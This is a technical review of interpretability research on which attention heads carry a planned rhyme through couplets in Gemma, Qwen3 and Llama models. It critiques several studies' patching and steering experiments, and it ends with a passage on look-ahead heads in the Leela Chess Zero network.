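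The experiments also do not show what the heads write, which could be the word "fear", its sound, or a set of possible rhymes. McLaughlin and colleagues decoded the output of the phoneme mover head in Llama 3.2, but Ma and Rui did not decode the outputs of these heads. A simple first test would compare the outputs for "fright", "night" and "fear". If the heads carry mainly sound, "fright" and "night" should produce similar outputs.

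### Which heads read the line break afterwards

In the patched runs, at least one head at a later position must read what the five heads wrote at the line break. The patch cannot affect the rhyme by changing the first word of the second line, because the prompt already contains "and hoped that". Ma and Rui did not test which later heads read the line break. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B attends to both the rhyme word and the line break while writing the second line, but they identified particular heads only in Gemma 2 9B.

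Later heads in Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, seem to take little or no information about the rhyme from the line break. Jacopin replaced the residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with that of a poem whose preceding line ended in a different rhyme. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was as low as 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), so the vector at the line break did reflect the change of word. Yet only 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other rhyme with the patch, compared with 4 without it.

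Ma and Rui also did not test whether Gemma 3 27B reads the line break in unpatched runs. The closest evidence is the blocking experiment by Maar and colleagues, which shows only that the model can rely on the line break when it has no access to the rhyme word.

Nobody has yet connected that result to the five heads. To test the connection, researchers could block attention from the second line to the rhyme word, and also block these heads' attention to it from the line break. If the model then failed to rhyme, but still rhymed when they blocked the same number of other heads instead, the five heads would be the normal source of the copy at the line break.

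## Heads that carry the rhyme to the word being written in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3

The five heads that Ma and Rui found in Gemma 3 27B bring the rhyme only as far as the line break, so other heads have to carry it to the output position. Maar and colleagues identified two heads that do this in Gemma 2 9B. In each Qwen3 model they studied, Hanna and Ameisen tested a group of five heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line, where the usable rhyme seems to stay. The two Gemma 2 heads attend to the rhyme throughout the second line, whereas the Qwen3 heads seem to attend to it only near the end of that line.

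### Two heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B in layer 27 at the line break. They then looked for positions near the middle of the second line where this greatly changed the next-token probabilities. One of their first lines ends in "reddish brick", and the model normally follows it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards "-ain" rhymes made "sun and rain" the more likely continuation after "enduring". The rhyme therefore already affects the choice between "every" and "sun" at that position.

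Steering alters only the line break, and the words up to "enduring" are the same with and without it. The change can reach the prediction only through heads in later layers that read the line break. Maar and colleagues searched for heads that read the direction of the steering vector, and two stood out: L30H3 (head 3 in layer 30) and L31H15. They tested this pair with activation patching:

1. Run the model with steering and store the activations of both heads at the last token, here "enduring".
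2. Run it without steering, but insert the stored activations at that token.
3. Compare the logits of the first tokens of the two continuations, here "sun" and "every".

In the second run, the line break still holds the "-ick" rhyme, so any movement towards "sun" comes from the two heads. Without steering, "sun" scores 2.60 logits below "every". With steering it scores 5.48 above, and with only the two heads patched it scores 4.61 above. The share of the steering effect that the heads recover is therefore

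$$\frac{4.61-(-2.60)}{5.48-(-2.60)}=\frac{7.21}{8.08}\approx 89\%$$

The same calculation for all four couplets gives:

| First line ends in | Next word without / with steering | Unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | "every" / "sun" | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "pain" | "in" / "quite" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "wing" | "where" / "bathed" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
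| "height" | "day" / "the" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In three of the four couplets, patching the two heads reverses the model's preference between the two tokens. The share recovered does not reliably predict whether this happens. If the two tokens were the only candidates, patching would raise the probability of the steered token from 3% to 81% in the "pain" couplet, where the share is 59%. In the "height" couplet, the share is 66%, but the probability would rise from 0.7% to only 26%, because even full steering makes the steered token only slightly more likely than the other.

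"Sun" begins a phrase that ends in a rhyme for "rain", although "sun" does not rhyme with it. The heads therefore supply information about the rhyme before the model needs the rhyming word, and the model uses that information to choose an earlier word in the line. The definition of backward planning requires this kind of effect.

The remaining 7% to 41% of the effect could come from other heads at the last token or from earlier tokens in the second line. Heads at "stood" or "years" may also have read the steered line break, and the patch leaves those positions unsteered.

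The four couplets show that the two heads can carry a rhyme, but they are too few to estimate how much the heads usually carry. Maar and colleagues chose positions where steering had a large effect, so the shares are weak evidence about a typical token. The enlarged steering vector also gives the heads a stronger signal than an ordinary couplet would. Maar and colleagues report the recovered share only for this pair of heads, so it can't be compared with the share for other pairs in nearby layers.

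The patch also tests only whether the heads are sufficient. Steering the model while holding L30H3 and L31H15 at their unsteered outputs would test whether they are necessary. If the model still preferred "sun", that would mean other heads can also carry the rhyme.

### The heads write the same thing at every word

L30H3 and L31H15 attend only to the rhyme word and the line break. Maar and colleagues report that this pattern stays constant throughout the second line. However, the heads contribute significantly to the next token only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line.

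The heads themselves are very unlikely to cause this difference. The vectors at the rhyme word and the line break do not change once the model has processed the first line. If the attention weights on these two positions are also the same at "And" as at "enduring", each head adds the same vector at both words. This vector makes the rhyme available throughout the line but can't determine when the model uses it.

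A later part of the model must combine the rhyme with information about the current position, such as whether the grammar allows a noun and how long the line already is. The feed-forward layers are the obvious candidates because they receive everything the heads have copied to a position. Maar and colleagues found that feed-forward layers 30 to 39 convert what the two heads copy into predictions of specific tokens. Patching these layers with their steered outputs recovers almost the entire effect of steering.

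This does not make the heads redundant, because the feed-forward layers can only respond to a new rhyme that some head has delivered. Their stored outputs contain that response and the response to anything else that steering changed at the last token, whichever head delivered it, so it is not surprising that patching ten consecutive layers recovers more than patching two heads. The result suggests that the heads' direct effect on the logits is small. If Maar and colleagues left the heads unpatched in this run, nearly all of the effect reaches the output through the feed-forward layers.

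In the "brick" couplet, the steering vector is an average over many lines that rhyme with "-ain", so it probably carries little beyond the sound. To favor "sun" after "enduring", later layers have to convert that sound into the start of a phrase that fits the sentence and ends in "-ain". The experiment does not show whether the model represents "rain" at this point or has learned more directly that "sun" is a good start in such a context.

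In the steered runs, the heads also receive conflicting information, because they still read the original rhyme at the rhyme word. Information that bypasses a steered line break therefore likely travels through them.

A rhyme can influence a line gradually. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes. After the first word of the second line, "Now", steering changed the most likely next token from "it" to "all", but the two probability distributions were still similar. At a comma later in the line, the distributions differed much more, with a KL divergence above 1, the researchers' threshold for a large change. They also saw lines in which a suitable rhyming word came before the line would naturally have ended. These mistakes would make sense if the rhyme is available throughout the line and a separate process determines when to use it.

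### Why Gemma 3 27B can lose one copy of the rhyme

In Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment, Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well after losing access to either the rhyme word or the line break, but not after losing both. Heads like L30H3 would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the rhyme word, 0.4 to the line break and 0.1 to everything else. These numbers are invented, but the softmax then fixes what happens when we block a position:

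| Blocked | Weight on the rhyme word | Weight on the line break | Weight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rhyme word | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Line break | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If both positions hold the same rhyme, at least 80% of the head's attention still goes to the rhyme when one position is blocked, compared with 90% normally. When both are blocked, the head can't carry any information about the rhyme. The small loss from blocking one position would also fit the results of the regeneration test, where the model scored highest when Maar and colleagues blocked neither.

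But two separate groups of heads, one for each position, would produce the same pattern. The block applies to all heads at once, so the test shows that the model can use either position, but not which heads do so. Maar and colleagues leave open whether models other than Gemma 2 9B also rely on only a few heads to carry the rhyme to later tokens.

### A different head for answering questions

L30H3 and L31H15 do not carry planned words in general. Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of questions whose expected answers begin with "a" or "an". For example, "an elephant" or "a whale" could answer "What large mammal is endangered?" Steering towards "whale" makes the model choose "a" more often, before it has produced the noun.

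The two rhyme heads contribute little to this task. Most of the relevant processing happens in later layers, where head 13 in layer 39 (L39H13) seems particularly important. The final feed-forward layers again determine the probabilities. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning for a rhyme and planning for an answer involve different circuits.

The evidence for L39H13 is weaker than for the rhyme heads, because the paper gives no recovered share for it. The paper also doesn't specify whether the head matters mainly for the article, the noun or both. The head may be in a later layer because the tasks differ. A sound has to be turned into a word that fits the sentence, which could take many layers, while "whale" is already a word. This is a guess, since nobody has decoded what L39H13 writes.

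### How Qwen3 turns to the rhyme near the end of a line

Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets in Qwen3 backward from the rhyming word. One of their first lines is "Fury burns where calm once stayed", which Qwen3 14B followed with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Their attribution graph for "laid" shows the following sequence:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active.
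3. These features make attention heads read the end of the first line, where end-of-line features are active.
4. The heads copy features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, where they stay active until the model outputs "laid".
5. End-of-line features become active again, and the model ends the line.

The features for "-ayed" can "stay active" only if some head reads the rhyme again at each new token, either from the first line or from an earlier word in the second line.

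Qwen3 also represents "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final "d", so it could get one right and the other wrong. In examples from Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen3 8B follows a line ending in "breath" with one ending in "tread", which matches only the vowel, and Qwen3 4B follows "spring" with "song", which matches only the final consonant. In Qwen3 14B, about 80% of second lines match the vowel, but only about 60% rhyme perfectly. It is unclear whether the missing part is lost when the heads copy the sound or later, when the model chooses a word.

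The third step is the crucial one for the heads, but the graph can't establish it, since the method holds attention weights fixed. The proposed mechanism is nevertheless easy to state. The features near the end of the second line change the query, and the end-of-line features in the first line change the key. As in Kamath and colleagues' decomposition, their joint contribution to a head's attention score is proportional to both activations, so it disappears if either feature is inactive. Suppose that a head in the middle of the second line gives the beginning-of-text token, an attention sink, a score of 4 and the end of the first line a score of 0. It then puts 98% of its weight on the sink. If the two features together add 6 to the score for the end of the first line, that position gets 88% of the weight. (These scores are invented.)

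### Turning the features up and down

Hanna and Ameisen tested end-of-line and near-end-of-line features by multiplying their activations. They count a feature as end-of-line if at least seven of its ten strongest activations come immediately before a token containing a newline, and as near-end-of-line if at least seven come two to four tokens before one. The tests used only couplets that the model had rhymed, so the rhyme rate with unchanged activations was 100%.

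| Features | Multiplied by | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | 5 | from the second token of the second line | the line ends early |
| End of line | −5 | after the completed couplet | the line continues for much longer |
| End of line | −5 | at the end of the first line | less than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Near end of line | 5 | from the third token of the second line | the rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
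| Near end of line | −5 | throughout the second line | less than 20% of lines rhyme |

The two rhyming rates below 20% and the early rhymes apply to models with more than 0.6 billion parameters. The five models studied have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Multiplying a feature's activation by −5 makes it negative rather than just switching the feature off. The transcoders' activation function never returns a negative number, so this puts the model in a state that normal text could not produce. Hanna and Ameisen read the outputs and found that the lines remained fluent, so general damage is unlikely. But such a large change could still disrupt rhyming without acting through attention.

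The early rhymes are more convincing evidence. An unspecific disturbance is unlikely to make a model rhyme sooner, let alone several times in a row, as the model did in lines with phrases such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". The near-end-of-line features evidently help determine when the model rhymes. They might do so by directing heads to the first line, as Hanna and Ameisen propose, or by making later layers use a rhyme that steady heads have already delivered, as probably happens in Gemma 2 9B.

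### Redirecting five heads in each Qwen3 model

To distinguish attention from other routes, Hanna and Ameisen examined the five heads in each model whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when the near-end-of-line features were multiplied by −6. These heads shifted the lost attention to the beginning-of-text token.

This shift supports the view that the features change queries. A feature in the second line can't alter the key at the end of the first line or at the beginning of the text, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones. It could change the keys of other tokens in the second line, but attention did not shift to those tokens.

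Then they reproduced the shift without touching the features. While the model wrote the second line, they moved all of the five heads' attention from the end of the first line to the beginning-of-text token. The share of lines that rhymed was far below 100%, but 20% to 30% higher than when they suppressed the near-end-of-line features. If these are percentage points, the results for the four larger models are roughly as follows:

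| Change | Lines that rhyme |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Near-end-of-line features suppressed | 0–20% |
| Five heads redirected | 20–50% |

On these figures, the drop from redirecting the heads is 63% to 80% as large as the drop from suppressing the features. This is a large effect for such a narrow change. The features probably also act through other heads, and perhaps through the feed-forward layers.

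The 100% baseline, however, probably makes the effect look larger than it is. The tests include only couplets that a model rhymed when it always chose the most likely token, so any intervention that changes the wording of the second line gives the model a new chance to fail. Hanna and Ameisen show how much this could matter in another experiment, where they took second lines that a model had written while steered towards a different rhyme, removed the last word, and let the model complete them without steering. Models of all sizes returned to the original rhyme only about 60% of the time.

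New wording alone could therefore account for a drop to around 60%. Relative to that figure, the drop from redirecting the five heads is 10 to 40 percentage points rather than 50 to 80. The comparison isn't exact, because the steered wording may itself have favored the other rhyme. Redirecting five randomly chosen heads that normally attend to the end of the first line would give a better baseline, but Hanna and Ameisen don't describe such a control.

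The test also doesn't show what information the heads carry. Moving their attention away from the end of the first line removes everything they read there, which could include a signal that the text is verse as well as the sound of the rhyme. The sound is a likely candidate because the attribution graphs show rhyming features in the first line activating similar features in the second. But the graphs sum over heads, so they don't show whether these five make that connection. A more direct test would be to insert the five heads' outputs from a couplet with a different rhyme, as Maar and colleagues did with steered outputs in Gemma 2 9B.

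### Steady attention and attention that switches on

The two mechanisms differ in when a head reads the rhyme:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | L30H3 and L31H15 | five per model, tested as a group |
| What they read | rhyme word and line break | end of the first line |
| Attention along the second line | constant | rises near the end |
| What determines when the rhyme matters | probably the feed-forward layers | near-end-of-line features, at least partly through queries |
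| Causal test | insert the heads' steered activations | redirect the heads' attention |
| Outcome | 59–93% of the steering effect | about 20–50% of lines still rhyme |
| Sample | four couplets | up to 100 couplets per model |

Changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B seems to act mainly through the $a(v'-v)$ term of the earlier split, where $a$ is the attention weight and $v$ is the value, because the weight stays high and the content changes. As Qwen3 nears the end of a line, the content at the end of the first line stays the same and the weight on it rises, so the change is $(a'-a)v$.

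These terms describe different comparisons, though. The Gemma experiment compares two rhymes at one position, while the Qwen3 experiment compares strong and weak attention to the same rhyme. Once a Qwen3 head attends to the first line, it presumably copies whatever rhyme is there, so a new rhyme would change $v$ in Qwen3 too. The attention weights in Gemma may also change somewhat under steering, because the vector that Maar and colleagues add to the line break can change its key as well as its value. The stored activations include both effects.

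More importantly, the two models combine the rhyme with information about how far the line has progressed in different places. Qwen3 seems to do this partly in the attention score, before the rhyme reaches the output position. In Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme is already at the output position, and the feed-forward layers probably combine it with that information.

Even this difference may partly reflect how the researchers searched for the heads. Hanna and Ameisen's ranking would have missed a head that read the rhyme steadily throughout the line, and such heads might explain some of the rhymes that survived the redirection. Maar and colleagues looked in the middle of the line for heads that read the steering direction, and a head that attended to the line break only at the last word might have been inactive there. Each model could therefore contain both kinds of heads.

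If the difference is real, it affects which words a rhyme can influence. Gemma's heads make the rhyme available from the start of the second line, so the model can prepare for it even in the early words. In Qwen3, words written before the heads attend to the first line would have little access to the rhyme through those heads, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding of little backward planning in Qwen3's couplets. Steering the larger Qwen3 models still changes the wording of their lines, sometimes before the rhyme, so at least some information about the rhyme probably reaches earlier words through other heads.

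## Heads whose attention shifts when the rhyme is swapped in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin argues that particular attention heads in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, carry a planning decision to the output and that no later layer corrects it. He calls this pattern prolepsis, from the Greek for taking something beforehand. The head he considers most important is head 5 in layer 21 (L21:H5) of Gemma 2 2B. Its attention to an earlier token drops when he swaps the rhyme of a poem. Unlike the researchers who studied Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3, he recorded where heads attend but did not alter any of them.

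### Swapping "about" for "around"

In the poem Jacopin uses most, the third line ends in "about". The fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage", where a word like "out" would complete the rhyme. He swaps the rhyme using features of a cross-layer transcoder:

1. He compares each feature's output vector with the vectors of all tokens in the model's vocabulary. For Gemma, this yields features for 98 words in 35 rhyme groups.
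2. He pushes two features for "-out" words down and one feature for "around" up, each with a strength of 10. Each change applies from the feature's own layer onwards.
3. He makes these changes at one token at a time and records the probability that the next word is "around".

At the last token of the prompt, the probability of "around" rises to 0.457. At every other token it stays near 0.00000005, the same as without any change. Jacopin ran this sweep for 136 combinations of poem and replacement rhyme. The peak was at the last token in 95 of them, but only nine reached a probability of 0.1 or more.

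Jacopin originally presented the sharp peak as a replication of the Claude result, in which changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break. But Claude still had the whole second line to write at that point. In Jacopin's poem, the rhyming word comes right after the last token, so even a model that doesn't plan ahead would choose it there. He also selected the "around" feature because its vector points towards that word. Adding the vector at the output position raises the word's logit directly, without needing a plan or a head to carry one.

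### The corrections of July 2026

Jacopin revised the paper in July 2026, after conference reviews and further experiments. He lists six corrections:

- What the first version called the planning site is the final token of the prompt. The line break is causally inert in these models, so the paper replicates the finding that a single position matters, but not which position it is. He now calls the final token the commitment site.
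- An exploratory analysis had found rhyme features active at the final token. Those activations were an error, because the code took the transcoder's input from after the feed-forward layer instead of before it. The steering results do not depend on this analysis.
- Three citations were wrong.
- Some numbers needed new labels, because the first version had mixed results for single pairs with the best result of a sweep.
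- Several claims are now narrower. He no longer claims to be first, in view of Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen3. Instead of calling transcoders necessary for observing planning, he says that the six other methods he tried failed. The idea that commitment takes more than 16 layers is now a hypothesis, and "architectural" refers only to the decoder-only models he tested.
- He now distinguishes his use of "prolepsis" from the word's established meanings in rhetoric, narratology and philosophy.

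Even the narrower claim about the six methods is hard to interpret. Jacopin judged them by whether the new rhyme word became the model's top prediction, but judged the transcoder features by how much they raised that word's probability. He acknowledges in an appendix that the top prediction was the wrong measure. The revised paper also still compares Claude's 70% success rate across 25 poems with 52.2% for Gemma and 77.7% for Llama, which are each the probability of a single word in a single poem.

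Jacopin's announced follow-up appeared in September 2026. He repeated the sweep for seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The effect peaked at the final token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. He also injected ten random features into Gemma. Each feature's effect on the word it promotes was also largest at the final token, so the location of the peak is weak evidence about rhyme. The height of the peak is more informative, because no random feature raised the probability of its word above 0.000004, while "around" reached 0.48.

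The suppressed features were inactive at the final token, so suppressing them only added the opposite of their vectors. This pushed the model away from "-out" words without removing any plan for one.

To match the Claude experiment more closely, he ended the prompt at the line break before the fourth line and steered the model there. "Around" then became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the original rhyme. Among lines that did not end in "around" itself, steering did not reliably produce an ending that rhymed with it. He regards this as a limit on the Claude finding, not a refutation. The line break does matter in some larger models, such as Gemma 3 27B in Ma and Rui's tests. He did not return to the attention heads in the follow-up.

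### The scan of 208 heads

Jacopin scanned all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers of 8) while swapping the rhyme in the "about" poem. For each head, he compared the attention weight from the output position to the "planning site" with and without the swap. These four heads changed most:

| Head | Weight before | Weight after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21:H5 | 0.316 | 0.270 | −0.046 |
| L20:H6 | 0.107 | 0.134 | +0.027 |
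| L17:H4 | 0.493 | 0.508 | +0.014 |
| L23:H5 | 0.057 | 0.048 | −0.009 |

Jacopin's interpretation is that L21:H5 attends less to the old rhyme while L20:H6 attends more to the new one. But L21:H5 keeps about 85% of its attention weight, and a change in attention may not affect the output. Jacopin reports no scan with random features, so we can't tell whether 0.046 is large for an intervention of this strength.

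The Gemma result comes from one prompt for each of two transcoders. L21:H5 has the largest shift in both scans, −0.046 with the smaller transcoder and −0.009 with the larger one. Its weight before the swap is 0.3157 in both, so the scans evidently use the same poem. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that L21:H5 matters for other rhymes.

Head 5 appears on the list in several layers, which Jacopin also takes as a sign of a dedicated channel. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so head 5 in layer 21 has no more connection to head 5 in layer 23 than to any other head in that layer.

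Jacopin presents the scan as filling a gap that Lindsey and colleagues had flagged. He quotes their remark that a crucial interaction seems to work by changing where heads attend, but leaves out the words "between antonym and large", which identify the interaction. The remark comes from a passage on how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in French, but in *candle-mi 0.1.7*, the documentation of Jacopin's software, the shortened quotation links to the section on poems.

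The underlying limit also applies to poems, but Lindsey and colleagues do not report a missing step of this kind in the rhyming circuit, so identifying L21:H5 does not resolve a question they had left open about planning.

### Which token is at position 23?

An appendix gives the planning site in the Gemma scan as position 23, whereas the sweep peaked at position 31. Jacopin doesn't say which token is at position 23, but we can count. If the beginning-of-text token is position 0 and each word, punctuation mark and line break is one token, the second half of the poem looks like this:

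| Position | Token |
|---|---|
| 17 | line break |
| 18–22 | "She wandered in the dark" |
| 23 | "about" |
| 24 | comma |
| 25 | line break |
| 26–30 | "And found a hidden passage" |
| 31 | the space at the end of the prompt |

The follow-up places the line breaks at positions 9, 17 and 25, which matches this count. The scan therefore appears to measure attention to "about", the word that sets the rhyme. The setting for one of the Llama poems also points to a rhyme word, "free", at the end of the second line. This is an inference from the appendices, and Jacopin does not discuss it. His July correction defines the planning site as the final token, which fits the sweep but apparently not the scan.

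Attention to "about" is arguably a better measure than attention to the final token. The final token is also the output position, so a decision made there would not need a head to carry it anywhere. The sound of "about" has to reach the output position, and L21:H5 is a plausible candidate for reading it, with an attention weight of 0.316. L17:H4 (0.493) and L22:H6 (0.250) are also plausible candidates, although their weights hardly change under the swap. However, a model that doesn't plan its rhyme in advance would also need such a head.

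It is also unclear at which token Jacopin changed the features during the scan. He introduces the scan by saying that the features modify the residual stream at the rhyme word. If he changed them at "about", the sweep includes the same intervention, which left the probability of "around" at its baseline. L21:H5 would then have shifted its attention without making the model output the new word.

If he changed the features at the final token instead, the scan should agree with a later test that used the same features and strengths at that token. But L21:H5 gained 0.023 of attention in that test, whereas it lost 0.046 in the scan. The two experiments must therefore differ in where they changed the model, where they measured attention, or both.

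### A feature in layer 22 cannot affect a head in layer 21

A layer's attention weights depend only on the output of earlier layers. The "around" feature is in layer 22 and writes only to that layer and later ones, so injecting it can't affect the three heads with the largest shifts, which are in layers 21, 20 and 17. One of the two suppressed "-out" features is in layer 25, which is also too late. Only the other, in layer 16, could have caused these shifts, so L20:H6 can't be responding to the new rhyme.

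The lists of heads fit this reading. With the smaller transcoder, the earliest feature that Jacopin changed is in layer 16, and the ten heads with the largest shifts are in layers 17 to 24. With the larger transcoder, the earliest changed feature is in layer 20, and the top ten heads are in layers 21 to 25.

L21:H5 shifts less with the larger transcoder, likely because the two scans suppress different features. Jacopin attributes the smaller shift to the injected feature being in layer 25 instead of layer 22, but both layers come after layer 21, so neither feature could have affected the head.

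When Jacopin injected "around" without suppressing anything, L21:H5 shifted by −0.0035, about one-thirteenth of the shift with suppression. He concludes that suppression clears the channel and injection fills it. But by the argument above, the head should not have shifted at all. Rounding probably isn't the cause, because runs with and without the injection perform the same calculations up to layer 21.

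The code may have applied the injection earlier than the paper describes, so some of the other shifts could reflect the new rhyme after all. Or the number may come from a run with different settings. The documented command for the injection-only run omits the suppressed features, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The layer argument, like the token count, is an inference from the published settings. Rerunning the scan would test it by showing whether attention shifts in any head before layer 22.

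### Different heads for each poem in Llama

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, no single head dominates. Jacopin found a different one for each of four poems:

| Original rhyme | Injected word | Earliest layer changed | Top head | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ee" | "that" | 9 | L15:H8 | −0.004 |
| "-ore" | "that" | 1 | L6:H12 | +0.025 |
| "-oo" | "that" | 11 | L14:H22 | −0.051 |
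| "-at" | "for" | 1 | L9:H13 | +0.023 |

He concludes that each rhyme depends on its own heads. But the poems also differ in which features he changed and in which layers, and a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. In the "-oo" poem, for example, no head before layer 12 could have shifted its attention.

Five heads are among the top ten in more than one poem, and Jacopin treats these as the recurring planning heads. Four of them (L5:H17, L6:H12, L6:H24 and L9:H13) recur only in the "-ore" and "-at" poems. In both, he changed the same layer 1 feature, which promotes the word "for", pushing it down in one poem and up in the other. These heads may therefore recur because they respond to that feature, whatever the rhyme. In the "-ee" and "-oo" poems, they could not have responded to anything he changed.

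The fifth recurring head is L11:H0. The poems it supposedly recurs in include a fifth poem that appears only in the appendix. But the appendix also states that this poem's top ten heads are all in layer 15, so one of the two statements must be wrong.

The total shift in attention was larger in Llama than in Gemma. Jacopin takes this to mean that Llama spreads the rhyme over many heads, and may spread it too thinly to sustain a choice. But if the total is a sum over heads, as it appears to be, Llama's could be larger because it has 512 heads and Gemma has 208. Early changes also leave more later heads that can shift in response.

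### The comparison with factual recall

Jacopin then tested whether the same heads in Llama respond when he changes a fact. He selected 89 pairs of prompts where the model answers both correctly. At the tokens naming the subject, he replaced the residual stream with the one from the other prompt, and recorded which heads changed their attention to those tokens. L15:H8 had the highest appearance rate, at 48.6%, 2.5 times that of the next head. In about 80% of these cases, it attended less to the subject after the swap.

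None of the five recurring rhyme heads is among the ten most frequent heads for facts, and Jacopin concludes that the two tasks use different heads. However, groups of five and ten heads drawn at random from 512 would have no head in common about 91% of the time. He also points out that the rhyme heads are in middle layers and the fact heads are in later ones, but the rhyme heads may be in middle layers only because he changed a feature in layer 1.

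L15:H8 is also the top head for the "-ee" poem. Jacopin considers it a general-purpose head that this poem happened to use, but the shift in that poem was only 0.004, so the claim is hard to judge. Maar and colleagues found better evidence for separate heads in Gemma 2 9B, where the two rhyme heads contributed little when the model answered questions.

### Do later layers correct the choice?

In his test on facts, Jacopin replaced the subject in different layers. The model's prediction changed in 22.5% of 596 cases when he replaced it in layers 0 to 3, in 17.6% for layers 8 to 11, and never for layers 12 to 15. He concludes that the model can't revoke its answer after layer 12.

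I think this conclusion is too strong, because the test changes the subject but not the developing answer at the output position. By layer 12, heads at the output position have probably read what they need from the subject, but it may still be possible to change the answer itself. Similarly, in Gemma 3 27B, late patches at the rhyme word lost most of their effect, although patches at the line break could still change the rhyme.

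Jacopin tested the claim more directly for rhyme. He steered Gemma towards "around" at the final token, then added a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25 only, raising its strength to twice that of "around". The probability of "back" rose only to 0.000014, while that of "around" rose from 0.457 to 0.509. The attention shift in L21:H5 stayed at +0.023 throughout, which he takes as a sign that the commitment had locked the head's attention. But a head in layer 21 could not have responded to changes in layers 23 to 25, because those layers run after it.

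The larger problem is that the model never chose "around" itself. The experiment adds the feature for "around" in layers 22 to 25, which include the layers where the correction would have to happen, so the result shows that one injected feature outweighed another. Jacopin also doesn't report whether the "back" feature has any effect in these three layers when nothing opposes it.

Another of his experiments suggests that later layers do overturn rhymes. He had Gemma write ten couplets with different groups of layers skipped:

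| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |

Without the last two layers, the model rhymed in eight of the ten couplets instead of two. Those layers must therefore replace the rhyme with another word in most of those eight. Ten couplets are too few to establish this firmly, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model commits to a rhyme and no layer reverses it.

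In Llama, rhyme words appear among the intermediate predictions in layers 11 to 14 but are gone by the last layer. Jacopin attributes this to the model's depth and suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to sustain a choice. He notes that Llama and Gemma also differ in training data, tokenizer and other details, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth. He adds that transformers in general may fail to reverse a strong prediction, because each layer adds to the residual stream and rarely cancels what is already there.

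### L21:H5 still needs a causal test

Jacopin did not ablate or patch L21:H5 in either paper. The layer-skipping experiment comes closest, but none of the groups he skipped includes layers 17 to 21, which contain the three heads with the largest shifts. He also did not decode what L21:H5 writes. Its attention to "about" could bring the output position the word's sound, its meaning, or something unrelated to the rhyme.

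*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveys the same 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B on ordinary web text and notes that no catalog of circuits exists for Gemma. It identifies L15:H0, L4:H4, L17:H3 and L22:H4 as induction heads. L22:H4 has the seventh-largest shift in Jacopin's scan with the larger transcoder, so his lists include at least one head whose known function is not specific to rhyme.

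The pairs of poems that Jacopin used in the follow-up to patch the line break in Gemma 2 2B would suit a causal test of these heads, because the poems in each pair differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme. Patching the line break hardly ever changed the rhyme, so when the model does rhyme, some heads probably read the rhyme word directly. The test would let the model write the fourth line of one poem up to its last word, then insert the outputs of L21:H5, L17:H4 and L22:H6 from the other poem at that position. If this switched the last word to the other poem's rhyme, and patching the same number of random heads did not, these heads would be carrying the rhyme.

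## Look-ahead and attention heads outside rhyme

In a couplet, the word that sets the rhyme is already in the text, so an attention head can contribute by copying. In other look-ahead tasks, researchers have found heads with a wider range of behavior. For example, one head links a future chess move to the current one, and others compare two numbers by where they attend.

### A head that links a later chess move to the first

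Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They ran it without the engine's usual search through possible moves, so the network processes a board once and gives a probability for each legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads, but not a language model. The 64 squares serve as its tokens, and attention can move information between any two of them. The square where a piece will land on a later move is therefore in the input from the start, whereas the last word of a couplet has no position until the model writes it.

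The researchers kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller version of it does not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela calculates a move's score only from the squares where the move starts and ends. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 has to reach one of those squares.

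They tested this by activation patching, using boards on which a piece had been moved, added or removed. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, which makes it less likely that a simple rule of thumb explains the difference.

1. They first patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
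2. They then patched one head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.
3. Finally, they set a single attention weight in this head to zero, the one with which the first move's square reads the third move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, which would turn 50% into 18%.

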